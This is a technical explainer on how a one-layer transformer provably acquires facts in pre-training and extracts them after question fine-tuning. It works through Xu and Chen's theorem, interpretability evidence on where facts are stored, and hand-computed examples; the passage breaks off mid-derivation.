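# How a one-layer transformer acquires and retrieves facts: the theory

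## What the theory tries to explain

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all large ones are transformers, which stack dozens of similar layers, and they learn an enormous number of facts from their training text. A small branch of machine-learning theory studies how this happens in a transformer with a single layer, which is simple enough for proofs. The central work, Xu and Chen's *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), mathematically analyzes such a network during its first training on plain text and during a later, shorter training on questions and answers.

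The theory tries to explain why a language model can reproduce a fact in the wording it was trained on but fail to give the same fact in answer to a question. Suppose that a model's training text contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" but no questions about birthplaces. After training, the model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", but it may still answer "Where was Marie Curie born?" with another city. This example is hypothetical, but Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li produced the effect in 2023 with invented biographies. Since the model can complete the sentence correctly, the fact must be somewhere in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Xu and Chen count this kind of failure among the causes of hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements.

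Developers usually respond by training the model a little further on questions with their answers. A model trained on questions about some people can then often answer questions about others whose birthplaces appeared only in the original text, but sometimes this transfer fails. Xu and Chen set out to explain why training on questions about some facts helps a model answer questions about others, and when it does not.

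The theory splits a fact into a subject ("Marie Curie"), a relation ("was born in") and an answer ("Warsaw"). Each wording of a relation is a template, so "was born in" and "hails from" are two templates for the same relation. Acquisition means predicting the training text almost as well as possible. Extraction means correctly answering a question about a fact that was in the training text but not among the practice questions.

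### How a transformer computes and learns

A transformer reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Real models split a name like "Marie Curie" into several tokens, but the one-layer theory treats "Marie Curie", "was born in" and "Warsaw" as one token each. The network represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding.

The training task is next-token prediction. Given the beginning of a text, the network computes a score for every token that might come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the only candidates are "Warsaw" with a score of 2, "Paris" with 1 and "Vienna" with 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The cross-entropy loss, which measures how bad the prediction was, is the negative natural logarithm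 of the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.41 if the text continued with "Warsaw" and 2.41 if it continued with "Vienna".

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions in the text. At the last position, the network compares the vector there with the vectors at all positions so far, uses softmax to turn the results into proportions, and mixes the vectors in those proportions. The mixture can contain the subject and the relation while leaving out filler words.

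The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the "feed-forward layer") then processes this mixture through a set of neurons, without using information from other positions. A ReLU neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its own weights, entry by entry, adds up the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron's weights might be the sum of the embeddings of "Marie Curie" and "was born in", where both embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Its output is 2 if the incoming vector is the sum of both embeddings, 1 if it is the embedding of "Marie Curie" alone, and 0 if it is at right angles to both. A second matrix converts the outputs of all the neurons into scores for the next token. If this neuron raises the score of "Warsaw", it does so half as strongly when the relation is phrased in unfamiliar words, and another city can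 then score higher, which is a simplified version of the gap between the two tests.

Gradient descent finds the weights. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows, and each step moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Pre-training starts from random weights and repeats such steps many times on plain text. The sentence about Marie Curie trains the network to predict "was born in" after "Marie Curie", and "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in". Neither prediction involves a question, so the pre-training loss can come close to its minimum even if the network cannot answer any questions.

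Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, in this case questions with answers. Low-rank fine-tuning restricts how the weight matrices can change. A rank-1 change is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, so 2,000 numbers determine all one million changes in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. Xu and Chen model this by replacing each gradient with the rank-1 matrix closest to it, and they prove results for both full and low-rank fine-tuning.

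### Where trained models appear to keep facts

Most of the theory places the facts in the MLP, based on experiments on larger networks. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that one can read an MLP as a lookup table. A neuron's input weights form a key, which the neuron compares with the incoming vector. Its output weights form a value, which the neuron adds to the output in proportion to the match.

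To find out what the keys respond to, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for common patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, for instance texts that end in "substitutes" or texts about television shows. Patterns like these are not facts. The values were much harder to interpret. If a neuron pairs a pattern with its continuation, the token that its value favours most should match the token that followed the key's strongest example. This happened for almost no neurons in the lower ten layers and for at most 3.5% in the upper ones. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but the great majority of neurons did not show a legible pair. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in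 a layer, and in about 68% of cases or more, the layer's top prediction was one that no individual neuron favoured.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) provided the evidence on facts themselves, using a new method called causal tracing. The method compares three runs of one prompt. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" spoils the prediction. In the last run, the experimenters keep the noise but restore a single internal vector from the clean run, at one position and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

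They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered as much as 6.6 points, with the peak in the middle layers, while restoring attention outputs at the same token recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the position where the model makes its prediction. They also inserted new facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, by making a rank-1 update to a single MLP matrix. On a benchmark of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases.

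The success of the edits is weaker evidence for where facts are stored than it seems. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers where editing works best are often not the ones that causal tracing identifies. It also notes that in practice experimenters restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in one of its examples, which limits how precisely causal tracing can locate a fact.

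Model families differ too. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models and confirmed the early MLP site for the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention contributed more than the MLPs. However, when they cut off those attention layers as a cross-check, the effect hardly fell, and the two measurements agreed only after they switched to zeroing the output of five layers at a time. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including a Qwen model, and found the early MLP site in all four, with early attention in a secondary role in Qwen and its descendant Dream. The MLPs in Qwen may still matter for another reason, because *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched seven models for MLP neurons that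 respond to one particular person or place and found the clearest cases in Qwen2.5-7B. The MLP site therefore seems real, but its importance relative to attention is unsettled for the Qwen family. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, also find that recalling one fact usually takes several layers.

Tracing examines a model after training. Another method is to freeze a component before training and see what the model fails to learn. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to memorise 262,144 random pairs, each worth 9 bits of information, while freezing either the MLP or the attention pattern's query and key matrices at their random starting values.

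| What trains | Pairs recalled | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 2.98 |
| Everything except the query and key matrices | 69% | 2.25 |
| Everything except the MLP | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLP also removes half of the trainable weights, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The MLP matters most there too, but trainable attention adds more than its extra weights can account for, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the two parts collaborate. The paper's earlier title, "Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes", separates their roles more sharply than these numbers support.

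Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) ran the experiment closest to the theory in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers on random sequences of 100 bits, then trained them on an entirely new set until they had forgotten the first. When they restored the old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, recall of the first set rose above chance without retraining. The MLP must therefore have stored at least part of what was specific to those sequences. Attention was still necessary, since networks with attention weights fixed at zero failed to learn the sequences at all.

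### Existence, training and observation

These interpretability findings all come from intervening on a trained network and inferring how it appears to work. They can fail to hold for another model family, as the Qwen results show, and they do not explain why training would produce the mechanism they describe.

A capacity theorem is a claim that suitable weights exist. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove several. In the simplest, each input token $x$ has a random embedding $e_x$, each possible answer $y$ has a random vector $u_y$, and $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$. They write down the matrix

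$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top}$$

and show that, if it has enough entries for the number of pairs, multiplying it by $e_x$ gives a vector that matches $u_{f(x)}$ better than any other answer. A matrix that stores pairs as a sum of products in this way is an associative memory. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, make the logical form explicit in their definition of storage cost: the smallest number of weights such that, for every possible assignment of answers, some setting of the weights gives each right answer the highest score. Nothing in that definition requires that training ever arrive at the setting.

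A training-dynamics theorem closes that gap by proving where a stated training procedure leads from random weights. Xu and Chen prove, under conditions on the network's size and the learning rates, that gradient descent with high probability brings the pre-training loss close to its minimum. They also bound the share of wrong answers after fine-tuning. They get these results with a less efficient model, in which every token's embedding is at right angles to all the others, so the embeddings must have more dimensions than there are facts. Nichani and colleagues can store far more facts than dimensions, but they analyse training only for a simplified attention head without an MLP. They therefore do not prove that training the full layer on the same task finds the weights that achieve this capacity.

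Explaining the puzzle about Marie Curie requires a theorem about training. Many settings of the weights predict "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in", but only some of them let the model answer a question after a little fine-tuning. The theorem must therefore show which setting pre-training reaches and how fine-tuning changes it, not just that a good setting exists.

Theorems of this sort are nearly always about one layer because they are hard to prove. The proof has to track how all the weights change together at each training step. By Xu and Chen's count, even a standard one-layer transformer has seven weight matrices and two normalisation operations. The output of attention is the input of the MLP, so the gradient for each depends on the current state of the other. With a second layer, the input to its attention would also change at every step while the first layer was still learning.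 Most earlier proofs avoided even the single-layer difficulty by leaving out the MLP, which is the part the experiments point to. Xu and Chen keep both attention and the MLP but simplify each.

Having only one layer also fixes the order of the steps. Attention must bring the subject and relation together at the last position before the MLP can look up the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed a different order based on their study of GPT-2 XL, in which the lookup happens earlier, at the subject's own position, and attention then carries the result forward. An MLP stores the facts in both accounts, but a proof about the first order does not automatically apply to the second.

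## The artificial language and the simplified network

Xu and Chen prove their results for an artificial language in which every sentence has exactly five tokens: a context token, an ending token, a subject, a template and an answer. The context token stands for all the irrelevant text before a fact, and the ending token marks its end. The sentence about Marie Curie becomes "context, end, Marie Curie, was born in, Warsaw".

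The language has $N$ facts, $N_f$ frequent and $N_r$ rare, each pairing a subject with an answer. For each frequent fact, the generating procedure draws $K$ different templates at random from the template set and writes one sentence with each. For each rare fact, it draws one template and writes one sentence. The multiplicity $K$ does not depend on the number of facts. Xu and Chen modelled this setup on the biography experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained some of their models on several rewordings of the same biography.

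Since all the embeddings are at right angles to one another, the embedding dimension $d$ must be at least the number of tokens. With $|R|$ templates, there are $2N + |R| + 3$ tokens, including the context, the ending token and the format token used in questions. All the embeddings have length 1 except the context vector, whose length is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. If $d$ is 10,000 and the context vector has length exactly $\sqrt{d}$, it is a hundred times as long as the vector for "Marie Curie". This long vector represents the irrelevant text around a fact, for attention to filter out.

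Next-token prediction would normally give four training pairs per sentence. Xu and Chen keep three:

1. The context predicts the ending token.
2. The context and the subject predict the template.
3. The context, the subject and the template predict the answer.

They leave out the prediction of the subject because it is close to a random guess. They also drop the ending token from the inputs of the second and third pairs, because its contribution is negligible next to the much longer context vector. The training set then has $n = 3(N_f K + N_r)$ pairs.

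A question consists of the subject and the format token, without a context or template, and the network must predict the answer. The format token replaces all the words that specify what is being asked in an English question such as "Where was Marie Curie born?" The network is fine-tuned on a random share $\beta$ of the questions about frequent facts, then tested on the rest of those questions and all the questions about rare facts.

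### Four people and three templates

A very small instance of the language has four people, three templates ("was born in", "hails from" and "is a native of") and a multiplicity of $K = 2$. Curie and Einstein are the frequent facts, and Noether and Bohr are the rare ones. Suppose that the random draw produces these six sentences, shown without their first two tokens:

| Sentence | Second training pair | Third training pair |
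|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | context, Curie → was born in | context, Curie, was born in → Warsaw |
| Curie hails from Warsaw | context, Curie → hails from | context, Curie, hails from → Warsaw |
| Einstein hails from Ulm | context, Einstein → hails from | context, Einstein, hails from → Ulm |
| Einstein is a native of Ulm | context, Einstein → is a native of | context, Einstein, is a native of → Ulm |
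| Noether was born in Erlangen | context, Noether → was born in | context, Noether, was born in → Erlangen |
| Bohr is a native of Copenhagen | context, Bohr → is a native of | context, Bohr, is a native of → Copenhagen |

Each sentence also contributes the pair "context → end", which brings the total to $3 \times (2 \times 2 + 2) = 18$. The four questions are:

- Curie, format token → Warsaw
- Einstein, format token → Ulm
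- Noether, format token → Erlangen
- Bohr, format token → Copenhagen

With $\beta = 1/2$, fine-tuning uses one of the first two questions and testing uses the other three. If the draw picks Curie, the fine-tuning set contains a person who appeared with "was born in" and "hails from", but nobody who appeared with "is a native of".

Setting $d = 16$ leaves enough dimensions for the 14 token vectors to be orthogonal and gives the context vector a convenient length of 4. This instance is useful for checking the definitions by hand, but it is much too small to satisfy the theorem's conditions.

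### From tokens to scores

To compare the last position with the others, a standard transformer uses one matrix to turn each token's vector into a key and another to turn the last token's vector into a query. The dot product of key and query gives the attention score. Only the product of the two matrices affects that score, so Xu and Chen merge them into a single matrix $Z$ and train it directly. If $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of the input tokens and $x_{\text{last}}$ is its last column, the attention proportions are

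$$\alpha = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X^{\top} Z\, x_{\text{last}}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

and the vector that reaches the MLP is

$$x_a = X\alpha + x_{\text{last}}.$$

The second term is a residual connection, which adds the last token's embedding to the mixture. A standard layer would multiply the embeddings by a value matrix before mixing them, but this one mixes them unchanged. It also has no positional encodings, so the order of the tokens affects the output only by determining which token comes last.

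Here $o$ is the context vector, $s$ the subject, $r$ the template and $p$ the format token. The table gives $x_a$ for the four kinds of input, first in general, then with uniform attention, and then with no attention on the context and equal attention on each of the other tokens.

| Input | General form | Uniform attention | Context ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| $o$ | $2o$ | $2o$ | $2o$ |
| $o, s$ | $\alpha_o o + (1+\alpha_s)s$ | $0.5\,o + 1.5\,s$ | $2s$ |
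| $o, s, r$ | $\alpha_o o + \alpha_s s + (1+\alpha_r)r$ | $0.33\,o + 0.33\,s + 1.33\,r$ | $0.5\,s + 1.5\,r$ |
| $s, p$ | $\alpha_s s + (1+\alpha_p)p$ | $0.5\,s + 1.5\,p$ | $0.5\,s + 1.5\,p$ |

When the context is alone, it necessarily gets all the attention, and the residual connection doubles its weight. Because of this connection, the subject has a weight of 2 when it comes last but only 0.5 when a template or the format token follows it.

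Training starts near the uniform column because the entries of $Z$ are initially small random numbers. For the input "context, Curie" with $d = 10{,}000$, the context part of the mixture has length 50 and the subject part has length 1.5, so a neuron with random weights responds almost entirely to the context. Xu and Chen say that this noise prevents an MLP from learning the facts if attention stays uniform. The context is at right angles to everything else, so weights that ignore it exist even under uniform attention, and the difficulty must lie in finding them during training.

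The MLP gives every possible output its own group of $m$ neurons. The score of token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\!\left(0,\; w_{i,k}\cdot x_a\right),$$

where $w_{i,k}$ holds the input weights of the $k$-th neuron in the group for token $i$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. In other words, the network averages the outputs of a token's neurons and multiplies the average by $\lambda$. Training changes only $Z$ and the matrix $W$, which contains all the $w_{i,k}$. With $d = 16$ and $m = 100$, $Z$ has 256 entries and $W$ has 25,600.

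The second MLP matrix averages within groups, and Xu and Chen fix it in advance. It is block-diagonal. The row for token $i$ contains $1/m$ in the columns of that token's neurons and zero everywhere else. Each neuron therefore affects only one token's score and can only raise it, whereas in a standard MLP the second matrix is also trained, and a single neuron can raise the scores of several tokens and lower those of others. This restriction makes the neurons' gradients simpler.

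It also means that no score can be negative. The network can lower a token's score only to 0, by making all its neurons output 0, and that token still adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator. If one token scores 5 and all the others score 0, its probability is 91% with 16 outputs but only 1.5% with 10,000. To reach 50%, it needs a score of about $\ln d$, or 9.2 with 10,000 outputs. The factor $\lambda$ makes such scores possible with small weights. Xu and Chen compare it to the scaling that normalisation layers perform in real transformers, and they set $\lambda = 200$ and $m = 100$ in their experiments with this network. An average neuron output of 0.046 is then enough for a score of 9.2.

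### The lowest possible loss

Even a perfect predictor cannot bring the pre-training loss to zero, because the input "context, Curie" does not determine whether "was born in" or "hails from" comes next. The lowest average loss, $\ln 2 = 0.693$, comes from giving each template a probability of 50%. If the predictor gave "was born in" 90% and "hails from" 10%, the average loss over Curie's two sentences would rise to 1.204. For a frequent fact with $K$ templates, the lowest possible loss on this prediction is $\ln K$.

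Everything else is predictable. The ending token always follows the context, a rare subject has only one template, and the subject and the template together determine the answer. Of the $3(N_f K + N_r)$ training pairs, only the $N_f K$ that predict a frequent fact's template have a lowest loss above zero, so the entropy floor is

$$H = \frac{N_f K \ln K}{3\,(N_f K + N_r)}.$$

If there are equally many frequent and rare facts, this simplifies to

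$$H = \frac{K}{K+1}\cdot\frac{\ln K}{3},$$

which is the expression that Xu and Chen label $H$ in their proof. It is 0.447 for $K = 5$ and 0.154 for the instance with four people. If every fact were frequent, the floor for $K = 5$ would be $(\ln 5)/3 = 0.536$. The formula also depends on which predictions the training set includes. In a variant without the context and ending tokens, where every fact has five templates, each sentence gives two pairs and the floor is $(\ln 5)/2 = 0.8047$, the bound that Xu and Chen print next to their measured losses.

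In the small instance, including the subject as a fourth prediction would raise the lowest possible average loss from 0.154 to 0.448 without teaching the network any more about birthplaces. Curie and Einstein each begin two of the six sentences, and Noether and Bohr begin one each, so the lowest possible loss on the subject alone is 1.330.

Since $H$ is above zero, what matters for acquisition is how far the loss lies above $H$. The small instance is enough to show, with weights chosen by hand, how a loss very close to the floor can go together with wrong answers to questions. Let attention ignore the context whenever there is another token, and divide itself evenly among the rest. Take $\lambda = 200$, and give all 100 neurons of a token the same weights:

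- An answer's neurons have a weight of 0.01 along its own subject, −0.06 along every other subject, and 0.02 along each template in which the fact appeared.
- A template's neurons have 0.04 along each subject that appeared with it, and −0.02 along all three templates.
- The ending token's neurons have 0.01 along the direction of the context, and all remaining weights are zero.

For Curie, the vectors $x_a$ from the earlier table then give these scores:

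| Input | "was born in" and "hails from", each | "Warsaw" | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| context, Curie | 16 | 4 | 50% for each template |
| context, Curie, was born in | 0 | 7 | 98.7% |
| Curie, format token | 4 | 1 | 2.2% |

In the second row, for example, each of the "Warsaw" neurons outputs $0.5 \times 0.01 + 1.5 \times 0.02 = 0.035$, and multiplying by 200 gives 7. The average loss over all 18 training pairs is 0.159, only 0.005 above the floor. The network completes all six sentences correctly but gets all four questions wrong. When asked about Curie, it gives "was born in" and "hails from" a probability of 44% each, because the format token has no effect on any neuron and the subject alone activates the templates more strongly than the answer.

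The signs of these weights mostly follow a set of reference weights that Xu and Chen define for their convergence proof. The only addition is the small positive weight between an answer and its own subject. Because the weights are hand-picked, they are not evidence that gradient descent would produce the same result.

### One relation in several wordings

All the templates in this language express the same relation, so the subject alone determines the answer. A network that could not tell "was born in" from "hails from" could still complete every sentence correctly. The template's presence signals when to output the answer. After "context, Curie" the correct output is a template, and after "context, Curie, was born in" it is "Warsaw". Without positional encodings, only the presence of a template distinguishes the two situations.

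Xu and Chen argue that this sequence discourages the network from memorising subject-answer pairs directly, because the network has to process a template before it predicts the answer. The template adds no information about which city is correct, so this is a claim about the effect of training. They also say that their analysis extends easily to several relations, but the theorem covers only one.

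In Nichani and colleagues' task, by contrast, the answer $a^*(s, r)$ depends on both the subject and the relation. Each relation has a separate set of answers, such as cities for "was born in" and academic subjects for "studied". Four people and three relations make twelve facts, compared with only four for four people and three templates in Xu and Chen's language. If the three relations are equally common, a network that uses only the subject can be right at most a third of the time.

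The filler also differs. Nichani and colleagues place the subject and the relation among noise tokens drawn at random for every sequence, so their network has to pick out two tokens from a changing background. Xu and Chen use a single context token, the same in every sentence, which their network has to learn to ignore. They say a small fixed number of different contexts would not change the analysis.

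Because the language has only one relation and one kind of question, the theorem applies only to that relation. If the people in the fine-tuning questions had, between them, appeared with every birthplace template, the theorem can be used to predict that the network will answer questions about other people's birthplaces, but not whether the same fine-tuning helps with questions about what those people studied.

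*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies a task in which the main difficulty is choosing the relation. The input contains two subject-answer pairs and a third subject, and the network must identify the relation that connects the pairs and apply it to the third subject. Given "Curie, Warsaw, Einstein, Ulm, Noether", it should output the relation "birthplace" and then "Erlangen". Given "Einstein, Princeton, Bohr, Copenhagen, Noether", the relation is place of death and the answer is "Bryn Mawr". Bohr was born and died in Copenhagen, so his pair alone fits both relations. The paper assumes that any two pairs together fit at most one relation, which makes the task solvable. It also builds the facts into the MLP as an associative memory, so the network does not have to learn them during training.

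## How gradient descent acquires the facts

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* reports that the MLPs of pre-trained networks behave much like the paper's hand-built associative memory. Xu and Chen instead follow the weights from random initialization through pre-training, in enough detail to describe what the neurons contain afterwards.

### What the theorem guarantees

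The first part of the main theorem defines acquisition. Under conditions on the learning rates, the size of the network and its starting weights, there is with high probability a pre-training step $t_p$ at which

$$\mathcal{L} < 0.001 + (1+\kappa)H.$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant of at most 1/2, and the learning rate in the last stage of training must not exceed $\kappa/64$. A smaller $\kappa$ gives a tighter bound but requires more steps.

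Acquisition in the theorem's sense guarantees that the network has memorised nearly all the facts only when $\kappa$ is small. With $K = 5$ and equally many frequent and rare facts, $H$ is 0.447, so the theorem allows a loss of 0.672 for $\kappa = 1/2$ and 0.453 for $\kappa = 0.01$. If the network completes a sentence wrongly, meaning that the right city is not its most probable token, the city has a probability of at most 50%. The loss on that training pair is then at least $\ln 2 = 0.693$, although its lowest possible loss is zero. The other predictions cannot offset this, because their average loss cannot fall below its own minimum. Since a third of the pairs are completions, the share of wrong completions is at most three times the excess of the loss over $H$, divided by 0.693. This limit is 2.4% for $\kappa = 0.01$ but 97% for $\kappa = 1/2$.

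The theorem also guarantees the low loss at only one step, which need not be the last. This is because the proof bounds the average loss over the final stage, which implies that at least one step has a loss within that bound. Fine-tuning starts from the weights at the last step, $T_p$, but this leaves no gap in the argument. The fine-tuning proof uses the sizes of particular weights, and the pre-training proof bounds those at every step of the final stage.

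In practice the loss can get close to the floor. Xu and Chen trained their simplified network on 1,000 facts with five templates each, in a variant of the language without context and ending tokens. The loss reached 0.8200 against a floor of 0.8047, which meets the definition with a $\kappa$ of about 0.02. The theorem does not cover this experiment because the embeddings were random and had only 50 dimensions.

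### How one step changes the weights

For a single training pair, let $x_a$ be the vector that reaches the MLP, $y$ the token that actually comes next, and $p_i$ the probability that the network gives token $i$. The gradient for the $k$-th neuron in token $i$'s group is

$$\nabla_{w_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\lambda}{m}\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[i=y]-p_i\bigr)\,\mathbb{1}[w_{i,k}\cdot x_a \ge 0]\;x_a,$$

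where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

If the next token is the neuron's own token, a training step adds a multiple of $x_a$ to the neuron's weights, in proportion to $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gave that token. If the next token is a different one, the step subtracts a multiple of $x_a$, in proportion to $p_i$. If the neuron's input is negative, its weights don't change. The weights of the "Warsaw" neurons therefore move towards inputs that "Warsaw" follows and away from inputs for which the network wrongly gives "Warsaw" a high probability.

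A neuron can therefore gain weight along a token only if some input containing that token is followed by the neuron's own token. No sentence in the small instance puts "Warsaw" after "Einstein", so the "Warsaw" neurons' component along "Einstein" can only fall from its random starting value. Xu and Chen prove this for every answer and every foreign subject, and for every template in which the fact did not appear.

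The attention matrix $Z$ has a more complicated gradient, but its effect on the attention scores is simple when the embeddings are orthogonal. Let $b_i$ be the rate at which the loss would fall if token $i$ had a larger share of the mixture, and let $\bar b$ be the average of these rates, weighted by the current attention proportions $\alpha$. For a training pair whose last token has length 1, the step changes token $i$'s attention score by

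$$\Delta a_i = \frac{\eta\,\|x_i\|^2}{d}\;\alpha_i\,(b_i-\bar b).$$

Gradient descent increases the attention on a token if it helps the prediction more than the current mixture does, and decreases it if the token helps less. The squared length $\|x_i\|^2$ is about $d$ for the context and 1 for everything else, so a step can move the context's score much further than any other token's. Because of the factor $\alpha_i$, the score of a token with almost no attention hardly changes, so the token continues to get almost none.

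### The three stages

Xu and Chen divide pre-training into three stages with different learning rates, $\eta_1$, $\eta_2$ and $\eta_3$. The step counts in the table leave out constants and, for the last stage, logarithms. The last two columns give the bounds from the detailed proof.

| Stage | Number of steps | Main change | Attention on the context, at most | Attention on the subject, relative to the template |
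|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | The network learns "context → end", and attention leaves the context | $1/(4d^2)$ | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 2 | $nm\ln d/(\lambda^2\eta_2K)$ | Neurons develop components along subjects and templates | $2/(3d^2)$ | 0.7 to 1.6 |
| 3 | $mN(N+\lvert R\rvert)/(\lambda^2\eta_3)$ | The loss approaches the floor | $1/d^2$ | 0.5 to 2 |

They see the sequence as a sign that learning-rate schedules are important. The theorem shows that this schedule works, but not that a constant learning rate would fail.

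### Two large steps against the context

A third of all training pairs are "context → end", and the context vector is far longer than any other, so the network learns little besides this prediction in the first step. In the small instance, suppose attention starts out uniform, all 16 possible outputs have equal probability, and every neuron is active. On the input "context, Curie", the first step raises the score of the ending token by 87 and the score of "was born in" by only 1.4, in units of $\eta\lambda^2/(mn)$. After this step, the network predicts the ending token whenever the context makes up a substantial part of the mixture.

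This is right only when the input is the context alone. On "context, Curie", more attention to the context would raise the score of a wrong token, so $b_i$ is strongly negative for the context, and the second step sharply lowers its attention score. The learning rate must be large enough for a single step to make this correction. In the theorem, it must be at least a constant times $\sqrt{mn}/(\lambda d^{1/4})$.

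The main text bounds the attention on the context by $1/d$. With $d = 10{,}000$, the context adds a piece of length at most 0.01 to the mixture, compared with 50 under uniform attention. The proof gives the smaller bounds in the table, which reduce that length to about one millionth. When the context is the only token, it still gets all the attention, so the network can keep predicting the ending token there.

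Nichani and colleagues also use attention as a filter in their capacity proofs, but they write down the key and query matrices by hand. The two-step argument shows how training can produce such a filter, but it relies on the same ending token always following the context in the artificial language. Because of this, the network makes one large, uniform error, which the second step corrects. Irrelevant text in a real document has no single continuation, so training would need another way to learn to ignore it.

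Experiments support the claim that the filter matters when sentences include a context. Xu and Chen report that an MLP with attention fixed at uniform reached a loss of 0.8068, almost at the floor, in the variant without a context. It could not acquire the facts from the full five-token sentences, whereas the simplified network with trainable attention could. After pre-training, that network's attention matched the theorem, with little on the context and similar amounts on the subject and the template.

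### The facts enter the neurons

In the second stage, the MLP receives a mixture of almost nothing but subject and template, and its neurons begin to specialise. The small instance shows how. Assume again that all outputs are equally likely and all neurons are active, but now let attention ignore the context and divide itself evenly between the other tokens. The next step changes the weights of the "Warsaw" and "was born in" neurons as follows, in units of $\eta\lambda/(mn)$:

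| Direction | "Warsaw" neurons | "was born in" neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Curie | +0.69 | +1.69 |
| Einstein | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Noether | −0.16 | +1.84 |
| Bohr | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| was born in | +1.31 | −0.19 |
| hails from | +1.31 | −0.19 |
| is a native of | −0.19 | −0.19 |

The first entry comes from four training pairs. The two completions about Curie each contain her vector with weight 0.5 and add $\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.5$, for a total of 0.94. The two pairs that predict a template each contain her vector with weight 2 and subtract $\tfrac{1}{16}\times 2$, because the network gave "Warsaw" a probability of 1/16 when the correct answer was a template. The templates get larger increases than Curie because the residual connection gives the last token three times the subject's weight.

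A step like this only works on active neurons. At random initialization, an input activates about half of a token's neurons. Xu and Chen show that if $m$ is at least $50\ln(6NK/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, at least 40% of the neurons in the relevant group are active for every training sentence and stay active throughout pre-training. For 1,000 facts, five templates and $\delta = 0.01$, the condition requires 746 neurons per token. Their experiments use 100, so it is probably stricter than necessary.

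By the end of the second stage, the scores of a subject's templates have reached at least about half of $\ln d$. With 10,000 outputs, this is a score of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of only about 1%, even though the right components are in place.

The last part of the proof works only if attention on the subject and attention on the template stay similar. They start out almost equal because the entries of $Z$ are initially tiny, and both then drift slowly because their vectors have length 1, which leaves the factor $1/d$ in the formula for $\Delta a_i$. When "was born in" is the last token, its own attention score changes with every fact that uses this template, whereas the score of "Curie" changes only with facts about Curie. Adding up the largest possible changes over all steps shows that the ratio of the two attention values stays between 0.5 and 2 if $d$ is large enough. They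 stay comparable because training is too short to separate them, since nothing in the argument pulls them back together.

### Why the loss approaches the floor

For the third stage, Xu and Chen use a standard technique from optimisation theory. They write down reference weights $W^*$ for the MLP that fit the training data almost perfectly, and show that every step brings the actual weights closer to $W^*$ as long as the loss is well above the floor. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, the loss cannot stay high for long.

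Apart from the random starting weights and a common factor, the reference weights for "Warsaw" are +6 along "was born in" and "hails from", and −36 along Einstein, Noether and Bohr. The weights for "was born in" are +5 along Curie and Noether, and −5 along each template.

Let $D_t$ be the distance between the current weights $W_t$ and $W^*$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Expanding the square after one step of gradient descent gives

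$$D_{t+1}^2 = D_t^2 - 2\eta\,\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_t,\,W_t-W^*\rangle + \eta^2\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_t\|^2,$$

where the angle brackets stand for multiplying the two sets of numbers entry by entry and adding up.

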